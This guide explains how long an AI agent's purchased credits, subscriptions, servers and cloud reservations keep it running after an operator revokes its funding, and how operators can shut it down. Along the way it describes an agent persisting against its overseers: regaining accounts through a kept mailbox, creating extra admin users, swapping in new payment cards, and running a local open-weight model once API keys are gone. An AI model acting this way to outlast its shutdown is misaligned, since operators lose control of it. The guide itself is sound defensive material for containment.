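When a provider retires a model, the credits stay in the account but requests for that model fail. The agent can start again once someone changes the model name in its settings, and an agent that can edit those settings may do this itself. If the replacement costs more, the balance buys fewer requests. A reseller can shorten or prevent the interruption. OpenRouter, for example, automatically tries another company that offers the model when one fails to answer a request. A failed request doesn't mean that the agent has stopped for good.

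### Whether the law allows credits to expire

Customers who lose paid credits sometimes argue that the credits count as gift cards. If they do, expiry after one year may be unlawful in the United States. California's *Civil Code section 1749.5*, as published by Public.Law, prohibits the sale of gift certificates with an expiry date. Since 1 April 2026, the California law has expressly covered electronic gift cards and similar digital products, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *On your mark, get set, go* (2026). The law firm CPM Legal says federal law prohibits gift cards from expiring in less than five years.

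API credits resemble gift cards in some ways. The customer pays in advance for a dollar amount, the seller records it online, and the customer can spend it only with that seller. Customers have likened other kinds of credits to gift cards too. In *Beer v. Fandango* (2025), members of a cinema ticket company's paid club claim that the expiration of their credits broke state and federal law. *ClassPass Class Action Challenges Platform’s 30-Day Credit Expiration Policy* describes a similar claim against a company that sells credits for fitness classes.

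Groupon, which sells discount vouchers, agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle one such case over expiry dates, according to Fortune's *Google sued for keeping cash balance on Google Play gift cards* (2015). But the settlement doesn't establish that Groupon broke the law, and vouchers differ from an account that a customer tops up and draws on for months.

Customers can reload API balances, which is a problem for the federal claim because the ClassPass complaint describes a gift card or certificate as a specific amount "that may not be increased or reloaded". A customer could reply that each purchase is a separate fixed amount with its own expiry date. Federal law covers some reloadable cards, but only those the seller markets as gift cards. OpenAI sells gift cards as a separate product, which makes it harder to argue that its API credits are gift cards too.

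The California claim looks stronger for an individual customer than for a business, which would probably have more difficulty with a law written to protect consumers. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1749.45* defines gift certificates broadly. It exempts some cards that work with several unrelated sellers, but credits from OpenAI or Anthropic work with only one. OpenRouter might claim this exemption because its credits pay for models from many companies, but customers buy the service from OpenRouter itself.

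The providers' contracts don't settle whether API credits may expire. OpenAI's contract states that a credit balance is not a "stored value account", but a court could look at how the credits work instead of what the contract calls them. OpenAI's contract also allows refunds where the law requires them, and Google's leaves customers any legal rights that a contract can't remove. No American court appears to have decided this. *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service* (Varona, 2026) reports a proposed class action against Anthropic in July 2026, which concerned usage limits.

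If a court ruled for customers, an abandoned balance would last longer. Without the one-year limit, $500 spent at $1 a day would last the full 500 days. An operator who waits for credits to expire therefore relies on a rule that a court could change, and leaves the agent running for up to a year.

### Stopping a balance at once

Cancelling an OpenAI billing plan doesn't stop an agent that still has prepaid credits. According to OpenAI's *Canceling API pay-as-you-go service*, cancellation turns off automatic reload but leaves the remaining credits usable. Disabling billing for a Google project doesn't fully stop an agent either, because the project returns to a free tier that still gives access to some models.

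The operator can stop the spending by revoking every API key that draws on the balance. The agent could spend all that remains through one forgotten key. At OpenRouter, management keys should be among the first revoked, because they let a program create and delete ordinary API keys. The operator should also cancel work the agent has already submitted, because Google warns that large batches of requests and long agent sessions can run past a project's spending cap.

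An operator who doesn't control the account can ask the provider to act. Since August 2026, OpenRouter's terms have let the company suspend or revoke keys when reasonably necessary to protect its service, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. Disputing the payment may also help at OpenAI, but only up to the disputed amount. If the agent made two $250 purchases and the operator disputes only one, credits from the other can still pay for requests.

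Closing the organisation's account ends the agent's access through it, but the organisation usually loses any unspent credits. Anthropic, Google and OpenRouter all keep them, and OpenRouter doesn't restore them if the customer reopens the account. The organisation can't transfer the balance to another account, so if it wants to use the credits itself, it can revoke the agent's keys and logins and keep the account open.

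## Annual software subscriptions

Companies usually buy email, file storage and team chat as subscriptions, with a licence, or seat, for each user. These subscriptions run for a fixed term, so if an agent buys an annual plan just before the operator revokes the card, the plan may last almost a year. But many vendors bill annual plans monthly, so it may also fail within weeks.

### Paying for a year and committing to one

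With *annual prepayment*, the customer pays for the whole year at once, so cutting the funding has no effect until the plan comes up for renewal. With an *annual commitment* billed monthly, the customer agrees to pay for twelve months and the vendor charges the card each month. If the funding is cut, the next charge fails and the vendor can suspend the service, but the customer still owes the rest of the year.

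Google sells annual subscriptions to Workspace, its email, documents and storage package, with payment either upfront or monthly. Suppose an agent buys ten licences on 1 March at $84 each per year, and the operator revokes the card on 1 June, just after that month's payment. If the agent paid upfront, it keeps access for another 273 days. If Google bills monthly, the payment on 1 July fails. According to Google's *Restore a suspended subscription*, the company suspends service if the customer doesn't fix a failed monthly payment within 30 days. The agent would lose access around 31 July, 60 days after the card was revoked, and the customer would still owe $560 for the final eight months of the subscription.

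Google collects the annual prepayment at the end of the first month, so an operator who revokes the card before then can stop the payment. The customer remains committed to the full year. An operator can check the card statement for the annual charge before assuming that the plan will run for a year.

Microsoft sells subscriptions for one month, one year or three years and, depending on the product, lets customers pay monthly, yearly or every three years. A subscription prepaid for three years could keep working for most of that time after revocation. GitHub, which hosts software code, bills paid plans monthly or annually in advance, according to ConductAtlas' *Payment and Billing Terms*. Slack, a team chat service, also offers monthly and annual billing.

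### What happens when a charge fails

The four vendors respond to a failed charge in different ways, and some don't publish a deadline.

| Service | After a failed charge | Refund for unused time |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | Suspension after 30 days if the payment was monthly | None on an annual plan, and the customer owes any unpaid balance |
| Microsoft 365 | New attempts every few days, with no stated date for suspension | Part of the price, usually only within seven days of purchase or renewal |
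| GitHub | Paid features lock, with no stated number of days | None, except where the law requires one |
| Slack | Reminders after 7, 14 and 21 days, then the Free plan after 28 | Slack credits, which the customer can't exchange for money |

The 28 days in Slack's *Failed or late payments* are added to the period already paid for, so in the example above, an annual Slack plan would keep its paid features for 301 days after revocation. The workspace would then move to the Free plan, which limits messages, files and apps. That plan has no renewal charge, so an agent that only needs to post a few messages could continue indefinitely.

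Google may cancel a subscription that has been suspended for more than 60 days, and the customer may then lose the data. But under Google's *Purchase, cancellation & refund policies*, a Workspace Individual subscription ends automatically seven days after a failed renewal. Business customers can also add a backup card, so the operator should remove any backup card before relying on these deadlines.

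The newsletter Office Watch left a Microsoft 365 Business bill unpaid to see how long the service would last. Its article *Will Microsoft 365 stop working if the plan is not paid* reports that the service ran for at least two weeks and that the first notice of a service interruption came after 19 days. This was an informal test of one plan, so 19 days isn't a reliable limit. When a bill goes unpaid, Microsoft keeps trying to charge the card until it sends the debt to a collection agency.

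Smaller software companies often act sooner. Cloudflare allows five days before moving a customer to a free plan, according to its *Troubleshooting failed payments*. CircleCI, which automatically builds and tests code, cancels ten days after the first failed attempt, according to its *Why did my payment fail*. Airtable, an online database, waits until the payment is 14 days late before acting. Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running software, retries the charge three times, the last time 15 days after the due date. These differences hardly matter for an annual plan, but for a monthly plan the grace period can be as long as the time left on the subscription.

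### How Microsoft subscriptions end

Microsoft used to give most customers a free grace period when a subscription reached its end date. Users kept normal access for 30 days. Only administrators could reach the data for the next 90 days, after which Microsoft deleted it.

Microsoft has removed the free 30 days for many customers. According to Microsoft's *Introducing New Paid Extended Service Term (EST)* (2026), the change applies to subscriptions that customers bought or renewed directly under the Microsoft Customer Agreement, one of its standard contracts, on or after 9 February 2026. Customers who cancel at the end of the term lose service immediately, although Microsoft keeps their data for 90 days. They can instead continue month by month at 3% above the standard monthly price.

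The old grace period still applies under some other contracts. Microsoft lists 90 days of continued access for many multi-year subscriptions bought through its enterprise and volume licensing programmes. An operator therefore needs to know which contract the company signed and when the subscription ends.

Before May 2026, a reseller could end a customer's Microsoft subscription by turning off automatic renewal. Under Microsoft's *Extended service terms (EST)*, if the reseller now does this without scheduling a cancellation, Microsoft converts the instruction within 24 hours into a paid monthly extension. The extension renews every month until the reseller cancels it or moves the customer to another plan. An operator who asks a reseller to "turn off auto-renew" could therefore accidentally extend the agent's access. The operator should instead ask for cancellation at the end of the term and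 get written confirmation.

An operator who bought a subscription directly from Microsoft should turn off recurring billing as well as revoke the card. If recurring billing stays on, Microsoft may renew the subscription for another year and pursue the operator for the unpaid fee.

Under the Microsoft Customer Agreement, customers can cancel for a partial refund only within seven days of purchase or renewal. After that, they can only stop the next renewal, and users keep their access until the term ends. A Microsoft moderator confirmed in March 2026 that the seven-day limit still applied (Dora-T, *Want to cancel subscription*). The older Microsoft Online Subscription Agreement allowed partial refunds later in the term.

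### What the agent can still do

An agent with a Google Workspace or Microsoft 365 account can send and receive email and store or share files while the subscription is active, even after the renewal is cancelled. According to Wix's *Google Workspace*, a customer who cancels a mailbox bought through Wix, a website builder, can read, receive and send mail only until the renewal date.

The mailbox may be the most important part of the subscription, because other services send password resets and login codes to it. An agent that keeps its mailbox may be able to get back into accounts the operator has just removed it from. The operator should take control of the mailbox early and keep it open, since the company may need the same messages to recover accounts the agent opened.

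Some subscription services also run automations. GitHub Actions, for example, runs programs on GitHub's machines on a schedule or when someone changes the code. The agent doesn't have to start these programs each time, so they can continue after its API credits run out. Apps connected to Slack can also keep posting messages or passing them to other services.

An agent usually does these things through the vendor's API, using a token. A token often carries the permissions of the user who created it. An agent with an administrator's token can therefore do much more than one with an ordinary user's, and may be able to add users, change the payment method or create more tokens.

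### Removing the seat and the token

An administrator can end the agent's access the same day, even if the company has paid for another eleven months. The company pays for a number of licences, and the administrator decides who uses them. Once the administrator removes a user, the vendor refuses that user's logins, even though the licence is still paid for.

Under Google's annual plan, a customer can remove user accounts at any time but can't reduce the number of licences until renewal. If a company with ten licences removes an agent's account, it gets no refund and its contract doesn't change, but it can give the spare licence to an employee.

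An agent that still has administrator rights could also use the spare licence to create another user. This would cause no new charge, so revoking the card wouldn't stop it. The operator should remove the agent's administrator rights before removing its seat, then check the user list for other accounts it created.

This can be difficult if the agent bought the subscription itself. Microsoft makes the person who signs up an owner of the billing account or a global administrator, the role with the widest powers. If the agent signed up with its own login, the operator may have to take over that login or ask Microsoft for help before removing anything. Slack lets whoever upgraded a workspace change its payment method, so an agent that bought the upgrade could replace a revoked card if it had another one.

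Removing a seat doesn't always remove every token, because some tokens belong to an app that a user connected to the workspace. The app may keep working after the user has gone, so the administrator should also revoke the agent's tokens, disconnect its apps and end its open sessions.

The operator should avoid deleting the whole subscription in a hurry, because its files may contain the only record of what the agent did. If an administrator explicitly deletes a Microsoft 365 subscription, Microsoft skips the 90 days in which administrators can recover data and immediately deletes files in SharePoint and OneDrive, its file storage services. Blocking the agent's login stops it just as quickly and keeps the files.

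An operator without administrator access may be able to stop the service through a reseller. Google lets resellers suspend a customer's subscription for up to 60 days, but they must suspend extras such as additional storage separately. Google gives no credit for the lost time on a prepaid annual plan. Microsoft's resellers can also cut off service. SoftwareOne's *What happens if I cancel my Microsoft subscription* says that a termination order makes the subscription unusable while billing continues to the end date. Both methods affect every user on the subscription, so they suit an account that only the agent uses.

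### When the plan is prepaid but the AI features are not

A company can pay for GitHub's basic plan a year ahead, but GitHub charges separately for automation and AI. Since 1 June 2026, it has charged for Copilot, its AI coding assistant, in units called AI Credits (GitHub, 2026). Each Copilot plan includes some usage every month, and customers can pay for more. Copilot's code reviews also use Actions minutes, which GitHub meters separately.

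Suppose a company has a prepaid plan that includes Copilot credits every month until the end of February, and it revokes its card on 1 June. Each month's credits cover ten days of the agent's work. If the company has blocked extra spending, the agent's AI features stop around 10 June and start again in July. By the end of February, the agent has worked for 90 of the 273 days. If GitHub bills the Copilot plan monthly instead, the credits may end after the next failed charge while the basic plan continues.

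If the company allows extra spending, the agent can keep working after 10 June, and GitHub adds the cost to the next bill. GitHub's *Billing date standardized to the first of the month* (2025) says that enterprise customers who manage their own accounts and pay by card are charged on the first of each month. The 1 July charge would fail. GitHub's *Unlocking a locked account* says that an account's paid features lock when a payment is past due, and it makes no exception for prepaid features. An unpaid bill for extra credits might therefore shut off the prepaid plan as well. Blocking extra spending limits costs, but it could also let the agent run for months longer.

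GitHub's budget settings determine which of these outcomes is more likely. According to news.baeke.info (2026), a budget for an individual user is a hard limit that covers both included and extra credits. Group and company budgets cover only extra spending and don't stop usage unless an administrator has turned on a separate setting. When a user reaches a hard limit, GitHub blocks Copilot's chat, command-line tool and agents. Lowering the agent's budget should therefore stop its AI features without affecting other users, but the agent could still read and change code with its token.

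According to GitHub's *Metered or usage-based billing options*, some customers can pay for licences by card and for metered usage through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Revoking the card then leaves the agent's automations and extra credits funded. Removing the card from the account cancels the plan at its next renewal, but GitHub doesn't allow the removal while the customer has an unpaid balance or billable usage in the current month. An agent that runs a paid automation every month can therefore prevent the operator from removing the card.

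The operator can avoid most of these billing problems by removing the agent from the organisation and revoking its tokens. The agent then can't use the organisation's included credits or run up charges for more. The administrator should also turn off any scheduled automations the agent created, because they may keep running and using paid minutes after the agent loses access.

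## Prepaid virtual servers

A *virtual private server* is a rented share of a physical machine. Software on the machine divides its processor, memory and storage among several customers, and each share behaves like a separate computer that runs day and night. The customer decides what runs on it. A website or scheduled task that an agent sets up there can keep running after the agent's API credits run out.

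Some hosting companies take a prepaid balance and deduct the cost of each hour the server exists. Others sell a contract for a fixed number of months. At some hosts, a server paid from a balance keeps running on credit after the money runs out.

### Servers that outlast their balance

DigitalOcean and Vultr, two large American hosts, charge for servers by time and bill customers on the first of each month. Both accept cards, PayPal and cryptocurrency, and both let customers pay ahead. According to DigitalOcean's *How to Pay Your Bill*, the company deducts each monthly bill from the prepayment and charges the rest to a stored payment method. When the prepayment reaches zero, DigitalOcean suspends only its language model service and the agents it hosts for customers. Ordinary servers keep running, and their cost goes on the next bill.

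DigitalOcean's *Droplet Pricing* lists a server with eight shared processors and 16 GiB of memory at about $0.195 an hour, or $4.69 a day. If an agent prepays $250 and starts this server on 1 June, and the operator revokes the card that day, the prepayment covers 53 days of use. The server runs for longer than that because DigitalOcean bills each month's use on the first day of the next month. It deducts $141 for June on 1 July, which leaves $109. On 1 August, 61 days after the card was revoked, it bills $145 for July, and the server is still running when the charge for the missing $36 fails.

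After a failed charge, the agent can't create new servers on the account, but existing ones stay on. If nobody pays, DigitalOcean powers them down and may later delete them. DigitalOcean's *Late Payments* states that the timing depends on the account and that the company publishes no fixed timelines. In March 2026, DigitalOcean gave a limit of 14 days between suspension and deletion, but it has since removed that figure.

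The formula for a prepaid balance in the first section therefore gives too short a time for these servers. A better one is

T = F + G

where F is the number of days from revocation to the first charge that fails, and G is the number of days the host then leaves the server running. In the example, F is 61 and G is unknown.

Charges fail sooner on expensive servers. A customer who prepays $250 moves into a tier where DigitalOcean may collect payment whenever the unpaid balance reaches $250, without waiting for the end of the month. A server with an Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI models, costs $106 a day. It would use up the prepayment in less than two and a half days and run up another $250 by the fifth day, so the agent would have received about $500 of computing for $250. The charge for the second $250 would fail, and DigitalOcean's *Prepayment and Resource Tier Terms* allow the company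 to suspend the account immediately.

Some hosts stop a server when the balance runs out. Ginernet, a smaller company, suspends it at the first hour the balance can't cover. The company emails warnings when the balance has ten days left and again as it gets lower. An operator who receives these emails may discover a server they didn't know about.

DigitalOcean's ordinary prepayments expire after 18 months, which matters only if the balance is large enough to run the server for longer than that. Money that a customer adds to the separate balance for models and hosted agents doesn't expire.

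### Why switching a server off doesn't save the balance

Hosts still charge for a server that is switched off, because they keep its processor, memory and storage reserved for the customer. Vultr's *How am I billed for my servers?* tells customers to destroy a server to stop paying for it, and DigitalOcean has the same rule.

An operator who switches off the server in the example still pays $4.69 a day for it. Anyone who can log in to the hosting account can turn the server back on, with all its programs and files in place.

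Vultr bills most servers for at most 672 hours (28 days) a month. A server kept all year therefore costs about 8% less than its hourly price suggests, and a balance lasts slightly longer than the balance divided by that price. Some types of server aren't capped, so the operator should check the last invoice.

### Contracts for a fixed number of months

OVHcloud, a French host, renews servers for one, three, six or twelve months. Customers can't cancel a twelve-month renewal once it is made, and any cancellation takes effect when the paid period ends. A server with the same start and end dates as the annual plan in the earlier sections would therefore run for the remaining 273 days.

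According to OVHcloud's *Billing and payment FAQ*, services renew automatically by default, and the company suspends them if the customer doesn't pay within seven days. The server in the example would then last 280 days. If the customer has chosen manual renewal, OVHcloud suspends the server on the expiry date and deletes it a few days later.

OVHcloud customers can also hold credit in a prepaid account, which the company always uses first for renewals. If the account holds enough, the server can renew for another year even if the operator has revoked every card. The operator should also cancel the service, and can ask OVHcloud support to return the credit.

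A server can also last longer than the period on its latest invoice if the customer renewed early. OVHcloud adds the new period to the existing expiry date, so a customer who renews for a year with six months left has 18 months. The expiry date in the control panel is therefore more reliable than the invoice.

### Suspension and deletion deadlines

Several hosts publish more exact deadlines than DigitalOcean. Liquid Web retries the card every Monday until it suspends the account. VPSDime's *When invoices are due, and what happens if you don't pay* describes a quicker process, with a notice on each of the first three days. Hostwinds gives hourly customers less time to pay than fixed-term customers. Contabo's *What happens if I miss a payment?* warns fixed-term customers that they may lose their server and data, but gives no number of days.

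| Host | Suspension after a missed payment | Deletion or termination after a missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean | Depends on the account | Depends on the account |
| Vultr | No number of days in its payment guide | No number of days in its payment guide |
| OVHcloud | 7 days with automatic renewal, at expiry with manual renewal | A few days after expiry with manual renewal |
| Contabo | No number of days in its payment guide | No number of days in its payment guide |
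| Hostwinds | From 1 day for hourly servers | 10 days for hourly servers, from 14 days for others |
| Liquid Web | 14 days | 28 days |
| VPSDime | 3 days | 10 days |

An agent's programs stop when its server is suspended, so the suspension date matters more than the deletion date for stopping it. The operator has until the deletion date to save evidence, and at VPSDime that is only a week after suspension.

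Hostinger, another large host, keeps expired web hosting plans for 30 days before cancelling them, and customers can download a backup during that time. This 30-day period is for website plans and may not apply to Hostinger's virtual servers.

### Extra charges that can stop the server

A server's price usually includes some outgoing traffic. DigitalOcean and Vultr both charge about a cent for each gigabyte beyond that, so an agent that exceeds this allowance by a terabyte adds about $10 to the bill. Vultr also charges 20% more for a server with automatic backups and $0.05 a month for each gigabyte of a *snapshot*, a saved copy of a server's disk. Additional internet addresses cost extra.

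These charges go on the same account as the server. DigitalOcean suspends accounts for any overdue balance and then powers down everything on them, so an unpaid $10 traffic charge can stop a server that costs far more. Vultr can also suspend a whole account for a late payment.

A failed payment isn't a reliable way to stop an agent, because the host may then charge another card. DigitalOcean tries the other stored payment methods when the default one fails. At Vultr, the newest payment method becomes the default and the older ones become backups. Vultr doesn't let customers delete the default method, so the operator may have to block that card through its issuer.

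### Refunds and payment disputes

Most of these hosts return little or no money. According to DigitalOcean's *Can I have a refund?*, the company doesn't offer refunds, but customers with extenuating circumstances can contact support. Vultr treats all payments as final. OVHcloud lets some customers withdraw from an order under certain conditions. HostGator's *VPS Terms of Service* give new customers 30 days to get a refund if they paid the first invoice by credit card.

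An operator will also find it hard to argue that the agent's order was invalid. OVHcloud's terms (2024) bind customers to any order sent from their account, including one sent by a program through its API.

A card dispute can end the service, but restoring the account can be expensive. Hostwinds puts the account on hold and terminates its services unless the customer proves that they own the payment method, repays the disputed amount and pays a $250 penalty for each disputed transaction. An operator who disputes three monthly charges of $20 would owe $810 to restore the account. This may not matter if the server belongs only to the agent, but a dispute would be a costly mistake if the account also hosts the company's website.

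### What a server can do without an outside model

A server can run ordinary programs without a language model, such as ones that host a website, collect prices from online shops every hour or forward messages between accounts. These programs follow fixed instructions, so they tend to break when something they depend on changes. If a shop redesigns its pages, the program that collects its prices may fail, and without a model the agent can't work out how to repair it.

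An agent that pays for its model with prepaid API credits can lose access to the model while its server keeps running, even when one company provides both. DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing* lists its model service as prepaid only. If the agent in the earlier example spends its whole $250 on model requests in June, the model service stops, but the server keeps running until at least 1 July, when its first bill is due.

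The agent could instead use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Revoking an API key doesn't affect a copy already on the server. The server's memory limits how large the model can be. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes about 4 GB, so it would fit comfortably on the 16 GiB server.

The model would run slowly, though, because the server has no graphics chip. To write each token (a word or part of a word), the server has to read almost all of the model's weights from memory. If it can read 20 GB a second, it can write at most about five tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take about 100 seconds or more.

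The agent also has to process its instructions and earlier results before it can answer, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For a 10,000-token prompt, that comes to 160 trillion operations, or 800 seconds at 200 billion operations a second. The agent would need 15 minutes for each step, so it could take 96 steps a day.

The two speeds are assumptions, and a real server could be several times faster or slower. Software can also save the results of processing earlier text, which makes later steps much faster. Even 96 steps a day would be enough to answer some emails or repair a broken program, if the model were good enough. A model this small makes more mistakes than the large ones that companies sell through an API, especially on long tasks.

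A server with a graphics chip would run the model much faster but use up the money sooner. DigitalOcean's cheapest costs $0.76 an hour, so $250 covers less than 14 days, compared with 53 days for the ordinary server. The operator should therefore look for model files on any server the agent used, including those without a graphics chip. These files are usually easy to find because each takes up several gigabytes.

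### Stopping the server

An operator who controls the hosting account can switch the server off from the host's control panel within minutes. This works even if the agent has changed the server's passwords, because the host controls the underlying machine. Deleting the agent's API key for the hosting account stops the agent from creating servers with that key, but programs on existing servers keep running.

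The operator should first remove the agent's logins and keys for the hosting account, so that the agent can't turn the server back on, and then switch the server off. The operator should then save a snapshot as evidence and destroy the server. At Vultr's prices, a 30 GB snapshot costs $1.50 a month, far less than most servers cost while switched off. The operator should limit access to the snapshot, because it contains the agent's programs and any passwords it stored, and someone could use it to start a new server.

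The agent may have created more than one server. Vultr lets a customer attach sub-accounts to a main account, which pays their bills. Servers on the sub-accounts stay online when the main account is suspended, according to Vultr's *Do Sub-Accounts Stay Active If the Parent Account Is Suspended?*, so the operator needs to check each sub-account separately.

DigitalOcean also runs some agents directly, without the customer setting up a server. It pauses their sessions when the prepaid balances run out, but a session can be set to resume automatically when someone adds money. An operator who tops up the account to keep other work going could accidentally restart the agent, so it is safer to end those sessions first.

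At OVHcloud, ordinary cancellation takes effect at the end of the contract, and anyone with access to the account can undo it until 24 hours before then. Customers can request immediate deletion, but must confirm it through a link or instructions sent by email. If the agent controls the mailbox, the operator has to regain access to it first. OVHcloud also refuses to transfer a service to a new contact while either account has unpaid bills, so an operator who needs to take over the agent's account should do it before the next renewal fails.

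Waiting for the host to suspend an unpaid account can make evidence harder to recover. DigitalOcean sends anyone who logs in to a suspended account to a payment page. In *Billing question payment restored account but droplet had already been purged*, a customer describes paying $126 to regain access to an account where the server appeared as "off", then learning that DigitalOcean had already deleted the server. This is one customer's report, but it is a good reason to save the files before the bill is overdue.

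If the operator doesn't control the account, the host can switch the server off. Most hosts accept abuse reports, and a public lookup of the server's internet address usually shows which company to contact and where. The report should include the address, the exact times of the activity with their time zone, and a short extract from the logs. Hosts reassign addresses to new customers, so without the times the host could identify the wrong server.

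DigitalOcean's *Terms of Service Agreement* lets the company suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk. The company can also end any customer's access at any time without notice, but this may destroy the data immediately. The operator should therefore ask the host to suspend the account and preserve the server's contents. The host may refuse both requests if the agent is only running a harmless website. In that case the operator has to either persuade the account holder to act or wait for the prepaid period to end.

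## Reserved cloud instances

An AWS Reserved Instance is a discount on matching virtual servers, which AWS calls *instances*, in a customer's account. It is not a machine set aside for one customer, although the name suggests that. The discount lasts for one or three years, according to AWS's *Reserved Instances for Amazon EC2 overview*.

An agent could therefore own a three-year reservation and have no computer. But the reservation stays in the account after the agent's machine is deleted, and the next matching machine gets the discount as soon as someone starts it. If the agent paid for the whole term in advance, the new machine's hours cost nothing extra. The operator should take away the agent's permission to start machines before deleting the ones it already has.

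A spending limit on a payment token may not prevent the purchase of a reservation, because AWS charges the payment method stored in the account. Any user with permission to buy reservations can commit the company to three years of payments.

### What a reservation covers

To get the discount, a machine must match the reservation's type, operating system, region (the part of the world where AWS runs it) and tenancy (whether it shares hardware with other customers' machines).

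The customer also chooses between two scopes, which cost the same. According to AWS's *Regional and zonal Reserved Instances (scope)*, a *regional* reservation applies anywhere in the region. For Linux machines on shared hardware, it also applies to other sizes in the same family, so an agent could replace one large machine with several small ones and keep the discount. A *zonal* reservation applies to one size in one Availability Zone, a group of data centres within the region. Only a zonal reservation holds capacity, so its owner can start a machine there even when other customers have taken the rest.

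Customers can queue the purchase of a regional reservation for a later date. A queued purchase should fail if the card has been revoked, but the operator should still cancel it in case AWS charges a backup payment method.

AWS offers three ways to pay. With *all upfront*, the customer pays for the whole term at the start and owes no hourly charge afterwards. With *partial upfront*, the customer pays part at the start and a reduced hourly rate for the rest of the term. With *no upfront*, the customer pays only the hourly rate. AWS charges the hourly rate even when no machine is running. AWS limits *no upfront* to customers with a successful billing history, so an agent couldn't use it in a new account.

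AWS now recommends Savings Plans over Reserved Instances. With a Savings Plan, the customer commits to spending a set amount per hour, such as $1. An agent with one could change to a different type of machine and still pay the discounted price.

Capacity Blocks, which AWS sells for machine learning, are closer to what "reserved" suggests. The customer pays for machines for a set period and can't cancel, change or transfer the booking. AWS may shut the machines down without notice in the last 30 minutes, so the end date on the order is a reliable limit on how long they run.

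### A three-year reservation after revocation

Suppose an agent buys an all-upfront, three-year reservation on 1 March 2026 and starts one matching machine. The operator revokes the card on 1 June, just after AWS collects the May bill. AWS counts three years as 1,095 days, so the reservation runs until 28 February 2029, 1,003 days after the operator revokes the card.

The agent has paid for the machine's hours, but AWS charges separately for its disk, public internet address and outgoing traffic. AWS bills each month's charges at the start of the next month. In early July it tries to collect the June bill, and the charge fails. The charge could fail sooner, because AWS may bill more often if it reasonably suspects fraud or a risk of non-payment.

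Once a bill is overdue, AWS can suspend the account as soon as it gives notice. ConductAtlas records this clause in the version of the AWS agreement dated 14 August 2026. The clause doesn't specify a number of days. On AWS's support forum, Kraig E. told a customer that a suspension can come at any time in the month if bills are unpaid.

The formula for servers in the previous section, T = F + G, therefore applies here. F is 30 days if the charge fails on 1 July, and G is how long AWS then waits before suspending the account. The machine lasts 30 days after revocation if AWS suspends the account on 1 July, or 61 days if AWS waits until the next bill fails on 1 August.

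With a suspension on 1 July, the agent has used 122 of the 1,095 days it paid for. The same machine without a reservation would probably have stopped at about the same time, because its payment would have failed on the same day. Paying three years in advance makes the machine cheaper to run but doesn't keep it running longer unless something else pays the small monthly bill.

Large companies often pay an agent's AWS bills with something other than the agent's own card. They can group their AWS accounts into an organisation, in which a management account pays for the member accounts. If the agent works in a member account, revoking a card that only the agent uses does not affect these payments, and the machine could run until 28 February 2029. The operator then has to remove the agent's access or close the member account.

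### What a suspension stops

According to David C in *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, a suspended customer can't reach its stored data or running machines, and its API calls to AWS fail, but AWS doesn't immediately delete the data or shut the machines down. It is unclear whether a program already running on a machine also stops. In *AWS account still suspended 5 days after payment*, a customer reports that a suspension took its applications offline, which suggests that the machines are at least cut off from the internet. If so, an agent running on one couldn't send requests to an outside model.

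AWS says that neither customers nor its support staff can delete anything in a suspended account. But if someone pays the overdue bill by credit card, services return automatically within minutes. An accounts department that pays an old AWS invoice could therefore restart an agent without knowing it.

To avoid this, the operator should delete the agent's keys and machines before the first bill fails. If the account is already suspended, someone should be ready to delete them as soon as the payment goes through. Reactivation may take longer for customers who don't pay by card, because they have to ask AWS for it. The customer with the offline applications had paid through Pix, a Brazilian bank transfer system, and was still waiting after five days.

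A customer who pays the overdue bill may still owe more, because storage and usage charges continue during a suspension, according to David C. AWS's customer agreement allows it not to bill for that period, but only if the account stays closed to the customer.

### From suspension to deletion

AWS closes a suspended account if nobody pays, and later makes the closure permanent and deletes the contents. Its pages give different timings. The oldest figures come from a help page that AWS (2016) last updated in 2019.

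| Source | From suspension to closure | From closure to permanent closure |
|---|---|---|
| AWS help page, updated 2019 | 90 days | Permanent "after 150 days", apparently counted from suspension |
| Kraig E., support forum | 30 days | 90 days |
| AWS guide to closing an account | Not covered | 90 days |
| AWS guide to reactivating an account, updated March 2026 | 30 days | 60 days |

The 30-day period between suspension and closure is fairly certain. The newest guide and the forum answer both give this figure, and the customer agreement lets AWS end the contract if a customer hasn't fixed the problem within 30 days of suspension.

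The time until deletion is less clear, because AWS gives both 60 and 90 days and doesn't explain the difference. Both figures would fit if the 90 days ran from suspension in some cases and from closure in others. The copy of AWS's closing guide on its European documentation site also gives 90 days from closure. An operator who needs files from the account should plan for 60 days.

To reopen a closed account, the customer must pay everything owed within 30 days of closure. If AWS suspended the account in the example on 1 July, it would close the account on 31 July. The operator would have until 30 August to pay and recover the files, and AWS could delete them on 29 September.

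Even these dates depend on AWS following its own guides, because the 30 days of file storage in its customer agreement don't apply if AWS ends the contract over non-payment. The operator should copy any evidence while the account still works.

### Credit that pays the small bill

The timetable assumes that the monthly charge fails. The charge will go through if the account holds enough money or credit, and a small balance could last a long time because the reservation has already paid for the machine's hours.

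Suppose the disk, address and traffic cost $10 a month, though the actual figure depends on the disk's size and the amount of traffic. The account would receive 33 monthly bills between the revocation and the end of the reservation, so $330 would keep the machine running for all 1,003 days. At $4.69 a day, the price of the DigitalOcean server in the previous section, $330 would last only 70 days.

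With AWS's Advance Pay, customers put money into their account, and AWS uses it to pay their invoices when they fall due. AWS charges the default payment method only when this balance is empty, according to its *Using Advance Pay* (2026). Revoking that payment method would therefore have no effect until the balance ran out.

Few agents are likely to be able to set this up themselves. Advance Pay is a preview for selected customers, and only an organisation's management account can use it. AWS (2025) has extended it to Europe, but customers still have to pay in US dollars. They also have to fund it from a bank account, and a credit card won't work, according to an answer in *can i advance pay for aws ec2 instance till a specific date*. The greater risk is that the company's finance team has deposited money for other projects and AWS uses some of it to pay for the agent's disk. In a busy organisation,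 though, those projects would also use up the balance much sooner.

Promotional credits could have the same effect. A $100 credit would pay a $10 monthly bill for ten months unless it expired first. AWS issues these credits under separate terms, so the operator should check when the credits expire and which charges they cover.

Other money in the account is less of a concern. AWS applies refund credits and unmatched payments to an invoice only when the customer asks. The operator can find these amounts and any Advance Pay balance in the summary that AWS (2025) added to its Payments page. None of this money keeps the machine running after someone closes the account.

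### Closing the account on purpose

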